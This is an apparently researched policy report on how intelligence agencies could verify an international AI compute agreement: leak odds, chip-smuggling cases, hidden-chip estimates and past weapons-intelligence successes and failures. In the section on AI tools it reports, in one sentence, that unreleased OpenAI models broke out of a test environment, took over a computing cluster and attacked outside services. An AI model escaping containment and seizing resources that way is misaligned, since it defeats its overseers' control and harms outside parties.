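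The essay is openly speculative and is about companies hiding rapid progress from the public, which its writer thinks is somewhat unlikely. The writer also concedes that foreign intelligence agencies might well find out and that the computing and electricity would be hard to hide. But the central point, that a small group can keep a secret, also applies to a government cheating on an agreement, and governments have more power over their staff than companies do. If 20 people each have a 0.05% chance of talking in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 1%.

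Automation could also help spies. If AI workers do the research and the operators record everything they do, one intrusion or one disloyal administrator could expose the entire project and provide the logs to prove it. A commenter on the essay similarly said that a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs or internal correspondence, to be believed. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train AIs that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Anyone cheating would have to remove or skip that training, and at least one person would probably know.

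Violations leave even fainter traces if an agreement restricts research as well as computing. Scher examined how governments could verify a ban on certain AI research, reasoning that better methods would let developers do more with the chips they are allowed. An earlier study that Scher cites found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than 8 H100-equivalents, the computing power of a single server. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters worldwide.

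Agencies could also watch AI researchers. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI development, though the figure could be anywhere from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is included. An agency would struggle to follow tens of thousands of people, but the group is small enough to help it narrow down suspects. It might notice that several specialists had stopped publishing or moved to the same unremarkable town. Scher and Thiergart earlier proposed tracking the hundreds to thousands of people with the skills for frontier AI or chip work. Scher adds that many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious programme would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

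Scher informally guesses that a ban's criminal penalties and stigma would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. Those who carried on would presumably be the most determined or the best protected, which wouldn't make an agency's job easier. If AI systems do the research, following human researchers becomes much less useful. AI systems are easy to copy, and smaller ones can run on consumer hardware.

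Automation replaces researchers much more than it replaces the people who pour concrete, install transformers and replace failed servers. If 500 of these workers were at a site and each had a 0.5% chance of talking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 92%, however few researchers were inside. They can report that a building exists and roughly how much power it takes, which may be all an agency needs to send a tip-off. They usually can't report what the chips are computing, so as research staffs shrink, agencies are likely to become relatively better at finding hidden sites than at finding out what goes on in them.

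The staff-size argument is weakest for small sites, where satellites are also least useful. A container with 100 chips needs only a few electricians, who may notice nothing unusual. Baker and colleagues reply that a very dispersed network would need many accomplices. That's true if the people tending the sites know what they are part of, but a careful state wouldn't tell them.

### Do AI tools help the spies or the people hunting them?

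*The Digital Case Officer* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, describes AI as both an existential challenge to traditional human intelligence gathering and an opportunity to transform it, but there is little public evidence for either claim.

The best example in the collectors' favour is a project on Chinese fentanyl trafficking. A Silicon Valley company used AI to analyse unclassified data for American intelligence, and found twice as many companies and 400% more people engaged in illegal or suspicious activity than human analysts working alone (Fortune, 2024). The longer list may not be more accurate. Finding front companies in a mass of trade data is close to what an agency would face with smuggled chips, but much less like recruiting an engineer inside a closed site.

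AI might also help to expose lying sources. Mulligan cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, based on their faces and eye movements, but expects it to do worse in the field. Even at 98% accuracy, if 20 of an agency's 1,000 sources were liars, the system would catch nearly all of them but wrongly flag about 20 honest sources.

AI has clearly made hackers stronger. Lohn told the commission that XBOW, an AI security company, had topped a leaderboard for finding software flaws, ahead of every human. IFP reports that in July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. An agency with tools like these could get into more networks. But defenders can use the same tools to find and fix the flaws first, and neither side's tools can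 easily reach a computer that isn't connected to anything.

The clearest real case of defence against leaks comes from a company, OpenAI. It built a custom version of ChatGPT to identify employees who had access to leaked information, according to a February 2026 entry in a list of incidents that AIWI, a group supporting AI whistleblowers, compiles from news reports. Knowing who had access doesn't prove who leaked the information, but it narrows the list of suspects.

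Mulligan expects AI to help security services most with street surveillance. They already have cameras near the homes and workplaces of suspected intelligence officers, but until recently they didn't have enough staff to study the recordings. AI can search months of footage for two people who keep passing the same spot, so a meeting that went unnoticed at the time can expose a source later. No system can tell which discarded paper cup has a memory card glued inside, but the service can check every cup dropped by a known intelligence officer.

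This suggests that AI helps collectors most with bulk data, such as trade records, and helps defenders most with monitoring people. A state hiding a data centre owns the cameras, controls the phone networks and can question anyone it likes, so it can use AI on far better information about its own citizens than a foreign agency can get. Mulligan still concludes that human intelligence will become more valuable, because technical collection will be cheap for everyone and full of fakes. But Mulligan means that each additional good report will be worth more, and says that the total supply could fall at the same time. Verifying an agreement takes enough sources that a lack of reports from them is evidence of compliance, and fewer, more valuable sources would not provide that.

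### What agencies are supposed to collect

In its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House called for US agencies to prioritise, collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security. It also wanted the Commerce Department to work with intelligence officials on enforcing chip export controls, partly by watching for places where buyers might be diverting chips. The National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which ranks what American agencies collect, is secret, so outsiders can't tell how high a priority either task is.

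Mulligan doubts that such priorities reach the field in a useful form. Headquarters can ask a case officer for a particular piece of information, but an officer who hasn't been asked may hear something valuable about AI and not recognise it. Mulligan wants every case officer to have basic training in the subject, and lists topics that intelligence customers are, or should be, interested in, including semiconductor supply chains, frontier model performance, evasion of export controls and incidents in which people lose control of an AI system. An agency that collected on all of these would pick up much of the information needed to verify a compute agreement, though counting another country's chips is not on the list.

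IFP's fifth recommendation is that the NSA, the CIA and the FBI devote collection resources to China's AI regulators, its chip firms, the executives and research leaders of its AI companies, and the computer systems described above. Staff from the agencies would work in one place under common leadership, and analysts would see all the raw intercepts and reports from human sources on Chinese technology. IFP also suggests hiring private AI specialists to help interpret the material. The aim is to warn American leaders when Chinese AI development poses an imminent danger, when someone is evading export controls, or when China is breaking its commitments on managing risk.

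Under the same recommendation, the agencies would help American AI companies keep out foreign spies through stricter compartmentalization of information, more monitoring and operations to deceive intruders. These measures make sense for a country protecting its lead, but under an agreement they would also make it harder for China to check American companies. China would have good reason to protect its own companies in the same way.

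*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would bar parties from interfering with each other's national technical means, a rule borrowed from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The draft treats signals collection as one of these means. It also includes channels for insiders to report wrongdoing, on the view that national technical means could not detect every dangerous violation.

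IFP's twelfth recommendation asks American agencies to develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's help, so that they know where foreign competitors keep large numbers of chips and what they use them for. IFP wants this partly because technical checks at declared sites can't rule out undeclared sites. It also expects agencies to do much of the verifying if governments want a deal before those checks are ready. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world are working on the checks.

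IFP's model is how American agencies track fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, to support international nuclear inspectors. The comparison is a little optimistic, because enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find by wiping a surface, and a training run leaves no comparable trace.

IFP proposes combining human sources and intercepts with satellite and infrared images and records of where AI chips have gone. The chip records could greatly reduce the work the other methods require. An agency that knows which freight company last handled a missing batch of chips has far fewer people to approach, phones to tap and networks to enter.

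## How do agencies trace networks that buy and move AI chips in secret?

A state that can't make enough AI chips for a hidden project has to buy them, and buying leaves records with the seller, the shipper and the bank. A procurement network is the group of buyers, shell companies, brokers and shippers that obtains controlled goods while hiding the real user. Most of what the public knows about chip procurement networks comes from American export controls. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department has mostly refused to grant one.

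The smugglers in these cases are hiding from Washington. Under a compute agreement, the buyer might be the state itself, which has more money and controls its own customs officers. Its purchases would be harder to trace, so the smuggling cases are only limited evidence of how well agencies could verify an agreement.

### From the order to the final user

Nvidia sells much of its hardware through server makers and distributors, so a chip may pass through several companies even in an honest sale. A smuggling network usually adds a buyer in a country the seller can export to without a licence. The buyer lies about who will use the servers, takes delivery, and hires a freight forwarder (a firm that arranges transport) to send them on.

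| Step | What the network wants people to see | Records that may contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | An ordinary company buying servers | Company registers, which give its age, address and owners |
| Payment | The buyer paying its own bill | Bank records of who sent the buyer the money |
| First shipment | Servers going to a permitted country | Export declarations and packing lists |
| Onward shipment | Harmless goods, or no shipment at all | The transit country's customs data, and the forwarder's emails |
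| Installation | The servers running where the buyer said | Serial numbers read on site, and the site's power supply |
| Final use | Nothing | Tenders, contracts, resale adverts and human sources |

Analysts look for inconsistencies between records. If Malaysian customs logged 100 servers coming in, and a week later the same forwarder sent 100 boxes of similar weight to Hong Kong as "computer parts", an analyst should check whether the servers are still in Malaysia. Serial numbers are the most exact of these records, because the manufacturer knows which customer received each machine. But smugglers can move labels to other boxes, so a careful inspector also switches the machines on.

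Researchers outside government can also trace some of these networks. C4ADS, a non-profit research group in Washington, used Southeast Asian trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025 (C4ADS, 2026). The shipments were worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) uses Chinese government records to identify the final buyers, and reports that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were often buried in large orders covering many products, and the sellers were often regional firms with no licence to sell Nvidia goods. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* uses the Chinese military's procurement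 notices in the same way.

These contracts name the final user, which customs data rarely do. But 56 chips would fill only seven standard servers. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the flow. They would miss a secret project, which wouldn't publish its tenders as a university might.

Company registers can also mislead. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. A register might truthfully list such a buyer as American. Finding the people who ultimately control it may mean tracing its ownership through several countries, some of which don't publish owners' names.

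American investigators can order Nvidia to hand over its sales records, and they have done so. A Chinese agency checking American compliance would have to steal those records or persuade Washington to share them.

### Smuggling cases from 2025 and 2026

In the largest case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, in March 2026 with illegally diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. He pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that the indictment describes $2.5 billion of servers going to a pass-through company. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million of servers went on to China in April and May 2025, and that brokers diverted most of what the company ordered. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers held about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents.

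Prosecutors say in that indictment that the pass-through company had no capacity to store or use so many servers. This would interest an intelligence agency because eighty thousand chips need at least 100 megawatts, so a buyer without a facility with that much power is suspicious even before anyone traces a shipment. Commerce officials put a hold on shipments to the company, but Epoch AI notes that the public charges came long after.

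A smaller case shows the paper trail better. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, near Los Angeles. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment cites a purchase order for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million, and a packing list showing that they went to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. Bank records show that two shipping companies based in Malaysia sent Earthmade more than $176 million in 2024.

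At that price, $300 million buys roughly 8,500 H100s, though some of the chips were older A100s. They would draw about 11 megawatts, around the size at which satellites begin to detect an undisguised data centre. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that prosecutors date the scheme to 2023 and 2024. The arrest therefore came about two years after the shipments, enough time for 8,500 H100s to complete some twenty training runs of 10^25 operations each.

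Other cases have moved faster. The Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty over at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips that they exported or tried to export between October 2024 and May 2025. The pleas came within five months of the last shipments. The evidence is firmer than in the other cases because the owner admitted the facts, but Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips as having reached China.

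Agencies can detect suspicious activity well before anyone is charged, as in the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. According to the official timeline in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, the Commerce Department's monitoring systems picked up suspicious activity in 2024. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records, and in June they visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the same month. The Justice Department then took over, and by December 2026 it was also asking Nvidia, as a witness, for information, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling*. The department has announced no charges against Megaspeed, and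 investigations of this kind can end without any.

Bloomberg reported that Nvidia took its own inventory of Megaspeed's sites and found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips. That leaves 50,000 chips unexplained. Epoch AI includes them in its tally of allegations but allows that none may have gone to China.

Investigators also try to track the goods. In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the practice, that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of servers they thought likely to be diverted. Some trackers were in the packaging and others inside the servers. Some smugglers know to look for them, and court papers in one California case quote a message telling a colleague to check carefully for trackers. Trackers also help only when a shipment is already under suspicion and the authorities let it proceed.

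### Watching or acting: the Khan network

Western agencies faced that choice on a much larger scale with Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch contractor to a uranium-enrichment company and took the company's designs for centrifuges, the spinning machines that concentrate uranium for reactors or bombs, back to Pakistan. He built a network of European suppliers for Pakistan's programme, and later used many of the same people to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. By around 2000 the network had a business manager in Dubai, whose computer company served as a front. The network later ordered centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia that made precision components.

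American and British intelligence penetrated A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, said in February 2004 that American spies had done so over several years and had identified its front companies, agents, finances and factories on three continents. Britain's Butler inquiry, which reported later that year, found that by April 2000 British analysts had linked Khan to enrichment equipment for a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. The two governments held off because they wanted to learn how far the network reached and what its other customers were building, and an early arrest would have warned everyone they had yet to identify. By early 2003 British analysts thought it too dangerous to let the sales continue.

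That October, the agencies acted on a consignment they had followed from the Malaysian factory to Dubai, where workers loaded it onto the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. German and Italian authorities had the ship diverted to Italy and found centrifuge parts in containers that the manifest listed as used machine parts. Libya gave up its weapons programme in December 2003, but it had been negotiating with Britain and the United States since March, so historians disagree about how much the seizure influenced that decision. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television, and the president pardoned him.

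By waiting, the agencies learned enough to dismantle a network rather than stop one cargo. But while they waited, Libya received centrifuges and a bomb design. Even with good intelligence, the searchers missed one container on the BBC China, and it reached Libya in March 2004.

The case for acting early is stronger for chips than for nuclear parts, because servers can be used to train a model within weeks of delivery, while Libya's crates of parts were still years away from a bomb. But seizing a shipment doesn't reveal where the chips were going, which is what an agency most needs to know under a compute agreement. An agency might reasonably let one small shipment through to find the building and stop the next, provided it was confident that it could track both.

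### Judging a buyer before the chips ship

Agencies can also assess a customer before any chips have gone missing. In 2023 the CIA sent a veteran officer to Abu Dhabi to assess whether the United Arab Emirates could be trusted with advanced American AI technology, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2026. According to NDTV Profit's summary of the report, the officer focused mainly on Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser. Washington was worried about G42, the Emirates' leading AI company, because it had business links with China and its chief executive had worked for a cybersecurity firm that American investigators connected with surveillance.

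After American officials raised these concerns, G42 removed Huawei equipment, tightened its compliance rules and relied less on Chinese technology. The Biden administration later agreed to a framework that gave the Emirates advanced chips under strict security conditions, and the Trump administration temporarily eased some of the restrictions.

A person who knows a customer's leaders may be able to judge whether the customer intends to keep its promises, which a customs record can't show. But during the mission the officer became a go-between for the two governments, and someone who has helped arrange a deal may find it harder to report that the other side is cheating. The account is also a newspaper's reconstruction, and neither government has published the assessment.

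### How much gets past the investigators

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first serious estimate. CNAS (2025) put the number smuggled to China in 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

Epoch AI uses two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China through the end of 2025. The first starts with allegations in indictments and news reports, which add up to 282,000 H100-equivalents. The modellers reduce that figure, because some allegations are wrong and some chips never arrived, and then divide it by the share of smuggling they think has come to light. Suppose 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. The true total would be 250,000 if investigators and journalists had found 80%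 of the smuggling, but two million if they had found 10%. Epoch AI's median for the share is about 25%, based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The upper end of its range is 80% in the main text but 60% in a note.

The second method uses evidence from inside China, where reporters have found brokers openly offering banned chips. Modellers multiply the number of brokers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, plausible values ranged from 38 to 150 brokers and from 204 to 12,000 chips per broker. Values near the middle, such as 75 brokers selling 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips, not counting the minority that bypass brokers.

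Epoch AI combines the two methods to estimate 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI compute. CNAS's figure is consistent with it, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because Epoch AI took much of its second method from CNAS.

The brokers can advertise because selling these chips is legal in China. A state that had promised to limit its compute would presumably avoid brokers who talk to reporters, so investigators would probably find a smaller share of its purchases. Smuggled chips also aren't necessarily hidden. Many are probably in use at ordinary Chinese companies, and Beijing could declare them if it joined an agreement.

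### Counting what is missing

Chip counting avoids having to guess at a detection rate, because it starts from what the factories made:

Largest possible hidden stock = chips made − chips accounted for

In 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's figures to estimate how many chips a hidden cluster could contain. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it assigned 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group and 3.36 million to "other" owners, a mix of smaller firms and unknowns. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace most of the 4.5 million, so they set the limit for a hidden cluster at roughly a million chips. They chose that limit by judgement and don't derive it.

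The 20.2 million figure is given as a number of chips, but the unit is probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* says that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, or about 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The number of physical chips would be smaller, because many newer chips each have the computing power of several H100s.

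The remainder is a small difference between two large estimates, so modest errors can exceed it. If the true total were 5% higher than 20.2 million, another million H100-equivalents would be unaccounted for. Without a list of serial numbers, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's revenue, uses financial analysts' estimates to divide the chips among the big buyers, and checks the result against those companies' capital spending. Nvidia discloses only that its largest customers account for about half of its data centre sales. If Nvidia's part of the world total is a little over 10 million H100-equivalents, each percentage point is more than 100,000 of them. Epoch AI moved several companies' shares of Nvidia's chips by one or two points to make its sources agree. Some errors cancel out. Google's own chips might amount to between 3.1 million and 4.5 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI assigns all of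 them to Google, so a mistake there changes both sides of the subtraction equally.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of China's share, so if a front company in Malaysia bought them, they are probably counted among the 3.36 million H100-equivalents with other owners. China would then hold about 1.8 million H100-equivalents (the 1.12 million in its share plus Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled). None of these chips are tied to a particular company, let alone a building. An American agency would start its search with a list of that size.

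A Chinese agency would have the opposite problem, since it would know who owns most of the chips but would still have to find out where they are and what they are being used for. Five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, or over 14 million H100-equivalents. If 1% of their chips were doing undeclared work, that would be over 140,000 H100-equivalents.

The count also has a gap because outsiders can't easily check how many chips Chinese factories make. IFP wants the Commerce Department to track where American companies sell their chips. Good sales records would make the count depend much less on financial analysts.

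The total also keeps changing. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, and chips can take months to get from the server assembler to a working data centre. So at any moment, many chips are missing for innocent reasons.

### What Plan A assumes

The most optimistic published estimate comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It imagines the United States and China agreeing to put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can audit. They would watch chip factories for new chips and find existing ones partly through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario, says the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips this way.

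*Plan A* estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that American officials carried out the policies competently and that China began a competent effort to divert chips a year before the deal. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later discovery. That is large compared with today's stock, but less than 1% of the about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world by the start of 2029 in the scenario.

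| Estimate | What it measures | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Compute with no known owner, worldwide | About 1 million | None given |
| CNAS | Chips smuggled to China in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | Compute smuggled to China through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| *Plan A* | Compute China could divert before a deal | 1.5 million H100-equivalents | 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute |

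Smuggling so far makes *Plan A*'s range look a little optimistic. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3% of the world's stock. Known allegations cover 282,000 of them, which leaves about 380,000 that nobody has publicly noticed. That is nearly 2% of the world's stock, above the top of *Plan A*'s range. However, American enforcers were working without China's help, while *Plan A* assumes that both governments open their chip suppliers to auditors. Its estimate also depends on the one-year head start. A government could hide more if it had been secretly setting chips aside for three years, or if it gathered up chips its companies had already smuggled in. *Plan A* says that members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

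Whether the remaining fraction is tolerable depends on the ceiling in the agreement. The bottom of *Plan A*'s range comes to about 20,000 H100-equivalents in a world stock of 20.2 million. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, that many H100s could reach the ceiling of 10^24 operations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in a day and a half, but would need about four years to reach Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27. A stock of 1.5 million could reach Aguirre's ceiling in under three weeks.

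## How often has intelligence found, missed or imagined secret weapons programmes?

Every estimate of hidden compute depends on a guess about how much investigators miss. Intelligence agencies have no public record of catching covert AI projects to base that guess on, and their record with nuclear and biological weapons is mixed. Western agencies badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear work before 1991 and the Soviet Union's biological weapons. They took years to learn about Iran's enrichment programme, and in 2002 they believed in Iraqi weapons that didn't exist.

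### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. Israel bombed Iraq's main research reactor in 1981, and soon afterwards Iraqi scientists began working in secret on uranium enrichment. Getting enough enriched uranium is the hardest part of making a simple bomb. Their main method used huge electromagnets. The United States had used this method in the Second World War but abandoned it as too expensive, so American analysts weren't looking for it.

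Intelligence agencies suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, summarises a declassified CIA study that found "no hard evidence" that it did, though the CIA thought a bomb would fit Iraq's ambition to dominate the region. But the agencies had no idea how large the programme was. When American bombing began in January 1991, planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. UN inspectors later found more than twenty.

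The inspectors found the enrichment programme with help from an Iraqi engineer, who defected to American forces after the war and described the magnets. In June 1991 an inspection team caught Iraqi trucks driving the equipment away, and photographed it while soldiers fired over their heads. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work in July, about nine years after it began. The inspectors had more power in Iraq than they had ever had anywhere, but they still missed a crash programme, begun in 1990, to make a bomb from reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring. They learned the details only in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

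Some of Iraq's secret work had taken place at a research centre that IAEA inspectors visited every few months. The inspectors checked the buildings Iraq had declared and had no practical way to look in the others.

### Soviet biological weapons after the ban

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its programme. Much of the work moved to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also made vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, later said it employed about 30,000 people at its height.

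The Soviet Union did not completely fool Western governments. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, and the United States suspected a leak from a local military laboratory. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, which some respected American scientists found believable. From 1984 the Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive biological weapons programme, but it could not say how large the programme was or show how it worked.

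The Soviet deception had lasted 17 years when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and provided conclusive evidence of the programme. Alibek defected to the United States three years later and confirmed much of Pasechnik's account. By then Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the work had continued after the ban.

This weakens the argument that large projects leak. If only 1,000 people at a time knew enough to expose Biopreparat, and one of them talked in 15 years, each person's chance of talking was about 0.007% a year. That is about a seventh of the lower of the two rates used earlier for the staff of an AI project. The real rate may have been higher, since agencies don't announce all their sources. Soviet staff could also rarely travel abroad, and the security service watched them closely, which made it harder to talk.

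### Natanz

On 14 August 2002 an Iranian exile group named two secret nuclear sites at a press conference in Washington. The group thought that Iran would make reactor fuel at one of them, Natanz, in central Iran. A few months later an American research institute used commercial satellite images to identify Natanz as an enrichment plant.

IAEA inspectors first saw the plant in February 2003. They found about 160 working centrifuges and parts for many more, beside underground halls big enough for some 50,000. Iran then acknowledged that it had been developing centrifuges since 1985, at first with designs and parts from the Khan network. So the IAEA had been unaware of the programme for about 17 years, although the plant was only two or three years old.

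Outsiders can't tell how late the agencies were. American officials later indicated that they had already known about Natanz and had been watching it. If so, the delay was shorter than the date of public disclosure suggests, and the exile group may have been repeating something a government wanted known. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work.

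Building Natanz in secret wasn't clearly a breach of Iran's obligations, because the arrangements then in force required Iran to tell the IAEA about a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Iran had broken its obligations in smaller ways, for example by testing centrifuges with uranium that it hadn't reported. If a compute agreement similarly required parties to declare a data centre only when the chips arrived, early discovery would be much less useful.

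The world learned of Natanz before it produced any enriched uranium, which left time for sanctions and negotiation. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. At least four of them built secret facilities that the IAEA's older inspection system missed. None had a bomb while a member, because somebody found the programme or the government abandoned it first.

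### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

In October 2002 the American agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of report. It stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of the agencies also thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

The nuclear judgement relied heavily on aluminium tubes. Iraq had tried to buy about 60,000 of them, and the agencies intercepted a shipment in Jordan in 2001. The CIA believed the tubes were for centrifuges. The US government's centrifuge experts, at the Department of Energy, thought they suited ordinary artillery rockets much better. Both sides had examined the same tubes, so intercepting more wouldn't have settled the argument.

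The claim about biological weapons came mainly from one man, code-named Curveball. He was an Iraqi engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that he had worked on germ laboratories mounted on trucks. The Germans passed on about a hundred reports but didn't let American officers question him. He admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

A third piece of evidence was a set of documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The United States gave copies to the IAEA in February 2003. The agency's staff quickly saw that they were forgeries, partly because one letter had the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years before its date.

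Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, put the case to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. He left out the Niger story, which his staff distrusted, and acknowledged that experts disagreed about the tubes. But he presented the mobile laboratories as fact and cited four human sources for them, including Curveball. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned nine months earlier that another of the four was a fabricator, but the warning didn't reach the people who checked the speech.

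On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Council that the Niger documents were not authentic and that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began 13 days later. The Iraq Survey Group, a mostly American team, then spent more than a year looking for the weapons. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, which meant the agencies had been wrong about the stockpile for about 12 years.

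A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It blamed poor collection, bad analysis and a failure to tell readers how much rested on assumption. Analysts knew that Iraq had hidden weapons before, so they took missing evidence as a sign of better hiding. The commission found no case in which political pressure had changed a judgement, but its remit did not include how politicians used the intelligence.

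Iraq itself had added to the confusion. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study based on declassified archives, notes that Saddam Hussein kept Iraq's capabilities vague to deter Iran. An AI developer could do the same for commercial reasons, by hinting at more computing power than it has. An agency that had recently missed a hidden cluster would also find it hard to accept that the next suspicious building was just a warehouse.

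### How accurate are agencies on average?

Famous failures are a poor guide to how often intelligence agencies are wrong, because governments investigate disasters but seldom investigate estimates that turned out to be right. Alex Bollfrass, a researcher then at Harvard, tried to correct for this by comparing Cold War estimates of foreign nuclear programmes with what historians now know. Bollfrass reported in Good Authority that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates, so the 2002 false alarm over Iraq was unusual. According to the Belfer Center's *The Half-Lives of Others*, the research concentrated on estimates of the West German, Chinese, Indian, Argentine and Pakistani programmes.

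The online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation* gives a lower figure for the early years. It covers close to 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether particular countries intended to build a bomb. Judged by one set of dates for when countries pursued weapons, 48.9% of the assessments from 1957–58 were correct, compared with 82.7% of those from 1960–66. Agencies had presumably learned from their first mistakes, but in AI they would have few past cases to learn from.

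Neither of these published averages shows what share of secret programmes the agencies detected, which is what a verifier wants to know. Most countries aren't secretly building a bomb, so an agency can be right most of the time by reporting that no country is. Suppose that it assesses 100 countries, of which five have a secret programme. If it reports that none do, it is right 95% of the time but has missed all five programmes.

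The historical sample has other gaps:

- Researchers can score only the documents that governments release. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* describes a British register of nuclear intelligence reports with several titles blacked out, most of them probably about Israel, which is one of the few countries to have built a bomb in secret.
- *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* counted only formal assessments that reached senior decision-makers. A correct warning that stayed on an analyst's desk doesn't appear.
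- Some reports are too cautious to be wrong. West German intelligence described India's nuclear programme in detail but offered so little analysis that it gave itself few chances to make a mistake.
- Nobody can score an estimate of a programme that is still secret.

The same study also looked at how American, British and West German agencies judged India and Argentina, which shows details that the averages hide. In 1969 British analysts promised six months' warning of an Indian nuclear test in the atmosphere, and longer for a full underground test, but they acknowledged that India might hide a simple demonstration. In August 1972 the Americans put the odds of a test in the next several years at about even and correctly predicted that India would call any test peaceful. They then paid less attention, and neither government had any warning when India tested in May 1974.

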